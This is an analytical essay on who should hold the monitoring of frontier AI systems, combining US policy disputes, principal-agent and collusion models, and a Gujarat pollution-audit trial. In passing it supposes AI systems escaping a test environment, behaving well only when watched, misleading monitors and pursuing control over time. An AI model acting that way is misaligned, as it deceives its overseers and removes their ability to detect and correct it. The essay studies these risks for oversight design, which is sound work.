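# Who should hold the monitoring of powerful AI systems, and whether civilian custody lasts

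## What it means to hold the monitoring of AI systems

Monitoring an AI system means finding out what it can do and what it is doing, before its release, inside the company that built it, and in use outside that company. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable of their time, which a few companies train. Those companies do most of the monitoring themselves. They also bring in outside evaluators, and several governments have set up testing offices. In the United States, officials and companies disagree over whether a civilian office or an intelligence agency should do the government's share of the monitoring.

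A monitor needs access to the systems, tests to run on them, records, staff and some power to act on what it finds. Custody means holding and operating those things. The overseen actor is the party being monitored, usually an AI developer but sometimes an AI system or a state agency that uses one. Civilian custody is custody by a body that is outside the armed forces and intelligence services and answers to elected civilians.

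A monitor can fail through capture, by coming to serve the interests of those it monitors, or through politicisation, by coming to serve the officials who control it. The usual protection against capture is separation, which means that the monitor does not depend on those it monitors for appointment, pay, access or career. Separation does little against politicisation, because a monitor with no ties to the companies may still depend entirely on a minister.

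### What there is to monitor

Computing hardware is the easiest layer to see. Developers train frontier models in data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a monitor needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and how hard they are running. Companies that rent out computing power record much of this for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw among their existing records. Few companies hold these records. Outside China, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a handful of cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold most of the data centres that can train large models. Electricity meters give a cruder signal, and infrared imaging can detect an undeclared site by its heat. But a monitor cannot distinguish AI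 training from a climate simulation by power readings alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a check would raise a false alarm.

A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. The monitor wants to know how much computation the run used, what data went in and what checks the developer made along the way. The amount of computation is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second pass that threshold in about 29 days.

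A cloud company can do that calculation from its own records. It can probably also tell training from other kinds of work, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Without the customer's code and data, it cannot see what type of training data was used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Software that sorts workloads by their power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, Ansari reports, but nobody has systematically tested it on a customer who disguises the work. Some developers run their own data centres, so the company being overseen also keeps the records. Ansari found no independent technical check on the computing figures that developers report under the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain.

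To test a model before release, a monitor needs the model itself, and often a version that the public will never use. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide a skill that a determined user could still draw out, so developers frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By default, only the developer has that version, the computing power to run it and the results of its own earlier tests. Outsiders get access by contract, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. An outsider who relies on published material cannot tell whether a company softened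 or withheld a bad result.

Developers' internal use of their models is harder to observe, and the stakes may be higher. Companies use their newest models on their own code and research, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get and with permission to launch training runs or change experimental software. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to know about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list includes how long the models run without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has deliberately tried to get a model to fool its monitors.

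Only the developer has the facts about a model used internally. A product on the market generates complaints, press coverage and independent research whether or not its maker cooperates. A model in internal use generates none of these, as Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. They contrast it with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

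When an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human prompting) is used outside the company that developed it, more parties hold part of the record of what it does. The company that runs the agent as a service sees its inputs and outputs. The websites, banks and software tools that the agent contacts see their own side of each exchange. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes three measures to connect these records: identifiers that show a request came from an agent, real-time monitoring that lets a company step in while something is going wrong, and activity logs for reconstructing events afterwards.

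Developers can build agents to write such logs automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee. Even so, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders still have limited visibility into agents, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. A summary of results cannot replace the full log. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that might book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way, which only the entire set of steps would show.

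Finally, for each incident, the monitor needs an account of what happened, the supporting logs and the date on which someone noticed. The developer normally has all of these, while a victim may have only the traces on its own network. Kwon and Casper compare California's SB 53, which gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, with New York's RAISE Act, which gives 72 hours. They find no independent way to verify a developer's reports in either law. California's law protects certain employees who blow the whistle but New York's does not, so a monitor in New York has one less way to learn about an incident that a developer would rather keep quiet.

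From the training run onward, the developer has nearly all the information before anyone else. The main exception is hardware records, many of which other companies keep for their own purposes, but these reveal the least about what a model can do.

### The five parts of custody

Custody has five parts. Access is the ability to reach the model, the logs, the premises and the people. Tests are the procedures and questions that turn access into findings. Records are the stored evidence, including evidence of past tests. Staff are the people able to run the tests and read the records. Authority to act is the power to respond to a finding, for example by delaying a release, ordering a repair or telling the public.

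Different bodies can hold different parts of the monitoring. In a hypothetical case, a civilian agency called the Office has an agreement to examine a finished model before its developer, Larch, releases it. Larch gives the Office an account on its servers, which lasts three weeks and which Larch may close. An intelligence agency wrote the tests for hacking skill; it keeps the questions secret and gives the Office a score. Five people carry out the examination. Three are employed by the Office, and two are on loan from an evaluation firm that also works for Larch. Larch stores the full logs on its servers. A minister has the power to delay the release.

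In the second week, the model escapes its test environment and reaches a computer it should not have been able to reach. The Office asks for Larch's logs, which record the steps, and Larch's lawyers are considering the request. The intelligence agency will not disclose which question the model was working on. The two borrowed testers have a theory, but they signed a confidentiality agreement with Larch. The account closes on Friday, and the minister receives a two-page summary that mentions one anomaly.

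Most people in that country would name the Office as its AI monitor, but the Office has only three employees and a temporary password. Custody can also move without any announcement. The minister could later ask the intelligence agency to supply the remaining testers, or tell the Office to send its reports to him alone, without changing any law or the Office's name.

### Who could hold it

Five kinds of body are candidates, and each has something serious against it.

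| Holder | Strongest reason for | Strongest reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the access, the logs and the specialists | Judges its own work, with its own money at stake |
| Hired evaluator | Brings expertise that governments lack | Depends on the developer for access and often for pay |
| Civilian agency | Can publish findings and answers to elected officials | Has far less staff and computing power than the companies |
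| Intelligence or military agency | Has deep technical talent and can handle secrets | Works in secret and wants the same systems for its own use |
| International body | Could cover developers in rival states | Lacks the tools to verify what states and companies declare |

Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving all monitoring to developers because, in other industries, companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record. They propose a profession of private auditors, which would also mean that governments need not supply all the expertise. In Persuasion in 2026, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama accepted that American state capacity in this field is "woefully deficient" but thought that handing the work to private actors could easily end in capture by the largest companies. Much depends on who controls the auditors' access. The Associated Press noted that the leading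 developers can currently limit that access or drop an evaluator altogether.

The advantage of a civilian agency is that it can publish what it finds. CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers until White House officials told it to stop in June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The disadvantage is a lack of resources. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that CAISI lacks the manpower, technical staff and computing power of the big companies. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can fix a shortage of money more easily than a conflict of interest, although specialists take longer to find than money.

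The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, already has the staff to monitor AI systems. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says it has one of the government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent. Its deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Critics object that outsiders cannot check its work. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as especially capable in cyber operations, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a developer "can't see or contest" it (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the same official helps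 set the standard and then applies it, with nobody outside to catch an error. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest. Horizon describes its work on putting commercial models onto the most highly classified government systems, so the agency would be monitoring products it also wants to use.

An international body is appealing because strict oversight in one country may push AI work to another, as Heim and colleagues warn. But a treaty inspector could not rely on a cloud company's goodwill, so it would need something like a meter inside the chip that counts operations and shows signs of tampering. Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most are the least mature. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, so for the next several years the practical choice is among national holders.

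### Two senses of "civilian"

"Civilian" can describe an agency's head or the agency itself. A civilian head is not a serving officer. A civilian institution is outside the armed forces and the intelligence services, with its own budget, career path and rules on secrecy.

The NSA is a combat support agency under the authority of the Secretary of Defense, according to an archived government page, *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)*, so it is not a civilian institution. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, is not a civilian either. The Senate confirmed him in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*, and the post also makes him commander of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

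The United States came close to having a civilian director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. A presidential review group recommended that civilians be eligible for the post and that the president seriously consider choosing one, as Wittes (2014) recounts in *Assessing the Review Group Recommendations*. Firstpost reported at the time that this would have been the first civilian director in the agency's 61 years. The White House chose to keep the NSA and Cyber Command under one person, which meant the next director would again be a military officer, according to The Hill's *NSA director to retain cyber war powers*. Congress has since barred any split until Cyber Command can operate separately, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*.

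Civilians still have some influence at the NSA. A Department of Defense (1971) directive required the deputy director to be "a technically experienced civilian", and since 2014 every new director has needed formal Senate confirmation. Neither rule changes what kind of agency it is. The NSA is civilian in neither sense when a general runs it, and a civilian director would make it civilian only in the first. Its staff would still work under the defence department's secrecy rules, for a department that buys and uses AI. Civilian custody therefore requires the institution itself to be civilian, whoever leads it.

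### When custody holds

A monitor can have a statute, a building and a director and still be unable to do the job. It is better judged by whether it keeps its access, can report unwelcome findings, can get them acted on, and survives a change of government or a crisis.

Access matters most when the organization being overseen has a reason to refuse it. A developer that opens its systems in an uneventful year shows useful goodwill, but the holder passes the test only if it still gets access when a product launch is at risk or an incident has just embarrassed the company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works by agreement with developers, and Ansari points out that this arrangement assumes they will keep volunteering.

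The holder has to be able to report findings that are unwelcome to the developer and findings that are unwelcome to the government that employs the monitor. Publishing them is the clearest evidence that it can, though a confidential report may be enough if it reaches someone who is free to use it, such as a legislative committee. If a monitor has never published anything awkward, outsiders can't easily tell whether the systems it watches are very safe or it has learned to leave such findings out.

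A monitor's findings can be acted on even if the monitor itself cannot stop a release. But someone must have that power, and must be required to respond to the finding within a set time and give reasons for doing nothing. Otherwise, whoever is being monitored can usually avoid the consequences of a finding by waiting, because a new model appears every few months.

Survival takes the longest to judge. A new government may want different people or different findings, and a crisis gives officials a reason to move the work to whichever agency seems most capable at the time. The holder passes if it still has the five parts of custody afterwards, and not only its name. The same test applies to military and intelligence agencies. President Trump dismissed the NSA's previous director, General Timothy Haugh, and his deputy in April 2025, and Reuters reported that no reason was given. The post stayed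 vacant until Rudd's confirmation eleven months later.

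## What formal models say about when a monitor stays independent

A monitor needs a reason to keep reporting unwelcome findings, since the people it watches would usually prefer silence. Economists and political scientists have studied these reasons with small mathematical models. The researchers specify a few actors and what each one knows and wants, then work out when one would betray another. Nobody can measure most of the quantities involved, so the models cannot predict what a particular agency will do. They are more useful for identifying which changes in circumstances would make an honest monitor compliant.

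### A favour in return for silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. A principal wants work done but cannot watch it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, the agent is a factory worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty ones and reports a figure, which may be false.

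If the engineer earns the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything the engineer knows for a flat wage. This stops working once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report would cost the worker money, so the worker will offer the engineer part of that money to prevent it, and the flat wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. In the most extreme case that Tirole considers, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

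Tirole thought such bargains were common and that most did not involve cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and told managers little about their own shops.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to a regulator, with Congress as the principal and a monopoly as the agent. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm gains by claiming high costs, because Congress then pays it more than it needs. The regulator investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the true costs. It can show Congress the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

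The condition that blocks collusion follows from what each side could gain. Call G the amount that the firm keeps if the regulator suppresses the proof. The firm will spend up to G on a favour, but only part of that reaches the regulator, because a secret payment carries legal risk and an official would rather have the cash than the dinner. Call the part that reaches the regulator k. The firm's best offer is then worth kG to the regulator. If Congress pays a reward s for producing the proof, the regulator does at least as well by reporting as long as

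s ≥ kG.

Suppose s is 50 and k is 0.4, so the firm must spend 2.50 to give the regulator a benefit worth 1. If G is 100, the firm's best offer is worth 40, which is less than s, so the regulator reports. If G doubles to 200, the best offer is worth 80 and the same reward is too small. The reward stops being enough once G passes 125, even if nothing about the regulator has changed. In the example of Larch and the Office, a rival's product launch could double what Larch would lose from a delay while the testers' pay stayed the same.

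The calculation treats k as fixed, but it may vary. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, found that the cost of a side deal depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. For instance, a very large favour might be harder to hide. If k fell to 0.25 when G doubled, the best offer would be worth 50 and the old reward would still be just enough. So a rise in G puts pressure on the monitor, but doubling the stakes does not necessarily buy silence.

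A government that fears collusion can try to raise s, the monitor's reward for reporting bad news. Few governments pay officials for each finding, but s can also be a punishment that officials avoid by reporting, such as a budget cut or an embarrassing investigation. The reward doesn't encourage false alarms in this model because nobody can forge the proof, but it would if the monitor's evidence were open to interpretation.

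Rules against taking a job with a regulated company are meant to lower k. Laffont and Tirole doubt that officials can enforce them well, and point out that a firm can also donate to the campaigns of elected politicians who have influence over the regulator. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often treat future jobs and direct bribes as substitutes. If they are, banning one will push some firms towards the other.

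Laffont and Tirole's main result is that Congress does best by making concealment less profitable, even though this makes production less efficient and raises prices. Congress offers a firm that claims high costs a contract with weaker rewards for cutting them, so a low-cost firm gains less by pretending its costs are high. An AI regulator could do something similar by responding to a bad test result with a short delay and a required repair, and keeping bans for the worst cases. The developer would then have less reason to pressure the testers, but also less reason to build a safe model in the first place.

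In Laffont and Tirole's solution, nobody pays a bribe because Congress designs the rules so that bribes are pointless. A lack of scandals is therefore poor evidence that a monitor faces no pressure. An agent could also pay the supervisor to stop looking, which would leave very little to discover because there would be no suppressed proof. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case and finds that the principal can ignore the danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. AI testing is often neither, since it needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

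Another approach is to divide the work among several regulators. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting the tasks and tools of monitoring this way can reduce the room each regulator has for harmful deals, even if none of them is public-spirited. Outsiders can help too. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) examines hearings where advocacy groups can challenge a rule proposed by a regulator that may side with industry.

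But interest groups with opposite aims can push a regulator in the same direction. In their main paper, Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the monopoly to produce less. Output is lower when Congress is badly informed, so the environmentalists, like the firm, want the regulator to withhold some findings, and the two pressures add up. Similarly, an AI developer that fears a delay and a security agency that wants to keep a newly found hacking skill for its own use could both gain if a civilian monitor keeps quiet about the skill, even though they disagree about most things.

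### When an armed agent obeys

An army has expertise, prestige and weapons that its civilian employers lack, and this is a bigger worry than bribery. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, adapted the principal-agent model to civil-military relations in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his approach suits African democracies, explains how it works. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and the military decides whether to do what they want, which Feaver calls working, or to follow its own preferences, which he calls shirking. An army can put in great effort and still be shirking if it pursues a goal the civilians did not choose. Officers who dislike a mission may also shirk by exaggerating its cost when they advise civilians, much as a mechanic may recommend an expensive repair to a customer who knows nothing about cars.

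The officers' choice depends on whether they expect civilians to notice the shirking and whether they expect them to punish it. In a simplified form, the military obeys when

B ≤ d × q × F,

where B is what it gains by shirking, d is the chance of detection, q is the chance that civilians punish what they detect, and F is the cost of the punishment. Feaver's addition is q. Earlier principal-agent models assumed that punishment followed detection automatically. Take B = 20, d = 0.8 and F = 50. If punishment is certain, shirking has an expected cost of 40 and the military obeys. If q is only 0.3, the expected cost drops to 12 and the military shirks, even though civilians detect just as much as before.

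American presidents have differed widely in how they respond to insubordinate generals. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals whose insubordination they consider beyond doubt. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell obstructed President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military, and kept his post until his term ended. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver's account, in which Cold War officers often disagreed with civilians but obeyed because monitoring took fairly little effort and punishment looked likely. Foot-dragging and hostile leaks became much more common in the 1990s, when officers expected less punishment and disagreed more with what civilians asked of them.

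In AI monitoring, too, punishment may be a weaker point than detection. A government could learn that a developer had broken an agreement and do nothing, because its own departments depended on that developer's models. It could be equally reluctant to discipline an intelligence agency that ran the monitoring and withheld an awkward finding from the legislature. In both cases, better tests would raise the chance of detection (d) but not the chance of punishment (q).

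Feaver intended the model for day-to-day control in countries where the armed forces already accept civilian rule. He doubted it would be much use where a coup was a real possibility, though *Agency Theory* argues he was too pessimistic.

### Guardians who could take over

An army strong enough to protect a government is usually strong enough to overthrow it. The economists Timothy Besley and James Robinson modelled this problem in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* ("Who guards the guardians?", 2010). In their model, a civilian government chooses the size and pay of its army, and the soldiers compare their pay with what they could get by seizing power. The government can buy their loyalty with high wages, but only if they believe the wages will continue. Otherwise, it may prefer an army too small to threaten it and accept a weaker defence.

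*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, begins with a ruling elite that builds a strong army to hold down the population. If the country later becomes a democracy, the new government inherits that army but doesn't need such a large force for repression. It will want to cut the army and cannot convincingly promise not to. Officers who foresee the cut have a reason to act before it happens, so planning a reform to prevent a coup can provoke one.

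A foreign threat can make a coup more or less likely. It forces the government to build up its army, which seems to make a coup easier. But officers who take power also have to face the threat themselves, so a grave one can keep them loyal, provided that the government knows how grave it is when it decides how much to spend. A government that needs its army is also less likely to cut it, so officers have more reason to believe its promises. Michael Desch argued in 1999 that civilian control is weakest when the threat is lowest.

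Legislatures face a milder version of the choice in Besley and Robinson's model when they decide how much power to give an AI monitor. An agency with full access to every developer's most capable models would have a lot of power it could misuse. But if the legislature keeps the agency small for that reason, the agency may be too weak to find anything.

### When a party keeps to a handover

The problem of promises that nobody can enforce later also arises outside armies. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explained why two sides may fight even when both prefer a settlement. The side growing stronger cannot bind itself to respect the terms once it is strong enough to break them. The other side foresees this and may refuse the settlement or fight while it still has a chance. In Powell's analysis, large, rapid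 shifts in power create this danger.

A simple version covers a party that has handed over control and could try to take it back. Call H the value to that party of honouring the handover, V the value of the prize, p its chance of success, and C the cost of trying, which it pays whether or not it succeeds. An attempt ends the benefits of the handover and is worth pV − C on average. The party therefore keeps to the deal while

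H ≥ pV − C.

Let H be 30, V be 100 and C be 20. When p is 0.3, an attempt is worth 30 − 20 = 10, which is less than 30, so the deal holds. When p rises to 0.6, an attempt is worth 60 − 20 = 40, and the deal breaks. The turning point is p = 0.5, where an attempt is worth 30. The party may have been sincere when it signed, since it had no reason then to break its word.

An outside guarantor can restore the deal by adding a penalty for an attempt. If the penalty raises C to 35, an attempt at p = 0.6 is worth 60 − 35 = 25, which is again less than 30. If the party keeps getting stronger, the guarantee only delays the breakdown, because it stops working once p passes 0.65. The party must also believe that the guarantor will act. If it sees only an even chance of that, the threatened penalty must be 30 to raise C by an expected 15. Among real handovers to civilians, Sudan's generals took power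 back in 2021, while Chile's never did after 1990.

A developer that has accepted outside monitoring could take back control by closing the monitor's access or getting the law repealed. H would include the public trust and government contracts that come with cooperation, and V would be the freedom to release models on its own schedule. The developer's chance of success, p, depends on its political influence and on how badly the government needs its products. If Larch can end an agreement whenever it likes and lose almost nothing by doing so, C is close to zero. With H at 30 and V at 100, the agreement then holds only while p is 0.3 or less. A statute raises C, since Larch would have to fight for repeal in public, but the government has to pass it while Larch is still too weak to block it.

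Raising H is an alternative to threats. Ongoing benefits that stop when cooperation stops, such as eligibility for public contracts, give the developer a reason to stay each year. A single concession at signing adds nothing to H afterwards.

### Checks that fail together

Governments often divide oversight among several bodies so that one can catch what another misses. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these checks stop being independent when the party being overseen is far more capable than all the overseers. His argument is conceptual and has no formal model. It also concerns a superintelligent AI system that governs within a limited mandate, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a system that is only being monitored.

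Rost starts with institutions in which oversight works reasonably well. A central bank may be unclear about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can employ their own economists, compare inflation with the target and replace the bank's leaders, so poor transparency does not weaken the other checks. If no human could follow a system's reasoning, legislators could not judge its explanations or tell which results it had caused, and they might be unable to enforce a penalty. All of these checks had relied on the ability to evaluate performance, which nobody noticed because that ability had always been there.

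Suppose three monitors each miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. Now suppose the system can fool any monitor in 10% of cases, and in the rest each monitor still misses the capability 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three then miss it in about 10.7% of cases, more than thirteen times as often. A fourth monitor of the same kind would reduce that only to 10.1%.

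Rost assesses six requirements for legitimate authority and argues that only three fail for this shared reason: that people can follow the justification of decisions, that they can hold the decision-maker to account, and that they can effectively contest what it does. The other three require that humans can correct or shut down the system, that its mandate stays limited, and that the wider order survives its failure. He expects problems with these too, but from different causes, and he thinks better institutional design might solve some of them.

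Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility also matters. In 2016 a Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. The program was simple enough to understand, but trade secrecy prevented people from doing so. Most of the difficulty in monitoring AI companies also comes from opacity. People can understand a company's staff, contracts and internal messages, so a monitor with legal powers and enough specialists can overcome much of the difficulty. But a monitor with full access to an AI system might still not understand it.

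Some checks require little understanding of the system. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has lost power, or that a permit to run a model has expired, without following the model's reasoning. These checks would keep some independence from expert evaluation, at least until a system could tamper with the power meter or persuade someone to renew the permit. Rost also suggests that several AI systems could check one another. This would help most if different developers had trained them on different data, because systems with a common origin might share blind spots and could form the kind of coalitions Tirole describes.

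Monitors can also fail together simply because they share a source of information. If a civilian office, a hired evaluator and an intelligence agency all rely on logs that the developer selects, one omission misleads all three, even if the system's abilities are modest. Laffont and Martimort's case for dividing the work assumes that each regulator has its own means of monitoring, but three bodies that rely on the same logs are closer to one monitor than to three.

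### What separation costs

So far the models seem to favour as much distance as possible between a monitor and the actor it oversees. Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and agents sustain secret bargains, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. But a tester who has spent two years inside a company knows which records are incomplete and which engineer will answer frankly, and her replacement has to learn this again.

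Strict separation also reduces the number of qualified people a monitor can hire. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that restricting later employment has drawbacks where industries compete for scarce expertise. This is a serious problem in AI, because many of the people who can examine a frontier model have worked for one of the few companies that build them, or hope to. A rule that excluded them all would make the monitoring office independent but leave it with very few people who could run the tests.

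The trade-off is between the chance that a monitor discovers a problem and the chance that it reports what it discovers. Suppose a monitor with close ties to a developer discovers 80% of serious problems and reports 60% of those, so the public learns of 48%. If a fully separate monitor discovers 40% and reports 95% of those, the public learns of only 38%. But if a law gives the separate monitor better access and its discovery rate rises to 60%, the public learns of 57%, more than it would from the monitor with close ties.

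These figures are invented, but they show that the case for separation depends partly on how many problems the separate monitor can find. In the example, it must discover just over half of all serious problems to match the insider. A monitor whose appointment and pay are independent can still have close daily access, so a government does not always have to choose between independence and access. Experiments, such as a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, are needed to measure how much more honest monitors become when the actor they oversee no longer chooses and pays them.

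### How well the assumptions fit

AI companies fit the collusion model fairly well. A company gains when a bad finding stays hidden, it usually knows roughly how much, and it can offer the monitor jobs, contracts and future access. Fines and lost sales hurt it, so Feaver's reasoning about expected punishment applies too. The hard proof that Laffont and Tirole assume is much less common. When an AI model fails to show a skill in a test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, and a friendly monitor can choose the more favorable interpretation without suppressing anything. A company is also less unified than the single agent in these formal models, because it employs many people who know what happened and any of them may talk.

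The guardianship models fit companies badly if taken literally, since a developer has no army. They fit better as an account of dependence, because a government that relies on a company for defence or public services may lose the ability to discipline it. The commitment problem applies to companies more easily, because the condition for honouring a handover does not require force, only some chance of regaining control and some loss from trying.

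Feaver's model is hard to apply to AI systems because it is unclear what counts as a preference in them. The model requires an agent that foresees punishment and wants to avoid it. Retraining or shutdown might deter only a system with lasting goals. Developers have one advantage over civilians who command an army, because they can shape a system's preferences directly through training. But they may not be able to tell whether the training worked. Rost cites research on systems that might appear well behaved during evaluation and pursue other goals once in use. A developer's tests would then overestimate the chance of detecting misbehavior, because such a system would misbehave mainly when it expected not to be watched.

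An AI system without a salary to offer can still influence its monitor by giving misleading explanations, or by being so useful that the monitor hesitates to report anything that would get the system withdrawn. The collusion condition can be stretched to cover usefulness as a kind of favour, but it does not cover deception, because a deceived supervisor has no evidence to trade. The condition for keeping a handover would apply to a system that pursued control over time, with p rising as its capabilities grew, but no outside guarantor could easily raise C for a system that did not care about the penalty. The argument about checks failing together fits AI systems better than companies, but only to the extent that the systems' abilities exceed those of every available overseer.

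In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress knows that the firm's costs take one of two values, so it can decide in advance what a proof is worth. But nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a new AI model might do, and a government cannot set a reward for reporting a danger it has not imagined. A broad duty to report anything unexpected is a partial substitute, though it leaves more to the monitor's judgement.

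The other assumption is that the principal wants to hear the truth. Laffont and Tirole treat Congress as benevolent and admit that this is an oversimplification. A minister who has promised voters an AI boom, or who wants a model for the armed forces, may share the developer's interest in keeping bad findings quiet and would then have no reason to pay the monitor for reporting them. Laffont and Tirole suggest another reading of their model, in which the agency and the legislative committee that oversees it form one coalition and the rest of the legislature is the principal. For an AI monitor, that would mean sending its findings to several recipients who do not all benefit from keeping the same findings quiet.

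## What field experiments show about who appoints and pays inspectors

In the Gujarat trial, economists measured how separating pollution auditors from the firms they audit affects the auditors' honesty. Related studies in Gujarat, Indonesia and Brazil covered how often officials inspect, who picks the targets and whether local people can do the checking instead.

### The audit market in Gujarat

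In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up an audit scheme because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and sent the results to the state's Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even with these safeguards, the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

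Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this arrangement produced reports nobody trusted. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

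The researchers and the board ran a trial with all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audit years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

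Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in smoke. They put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The repeat measurements found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up results that would keep a plant out of trouble without attracting attention.

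Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. At plants under the old rules, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors' own readings. If auditors never invented a violation, they reported roughly a third of the real ones under the old rules and about 86% under the new rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

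The new rules made the same audit firms report more truthfully, so they did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, it was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, when the plant could not dismiss it and someone might check its work.

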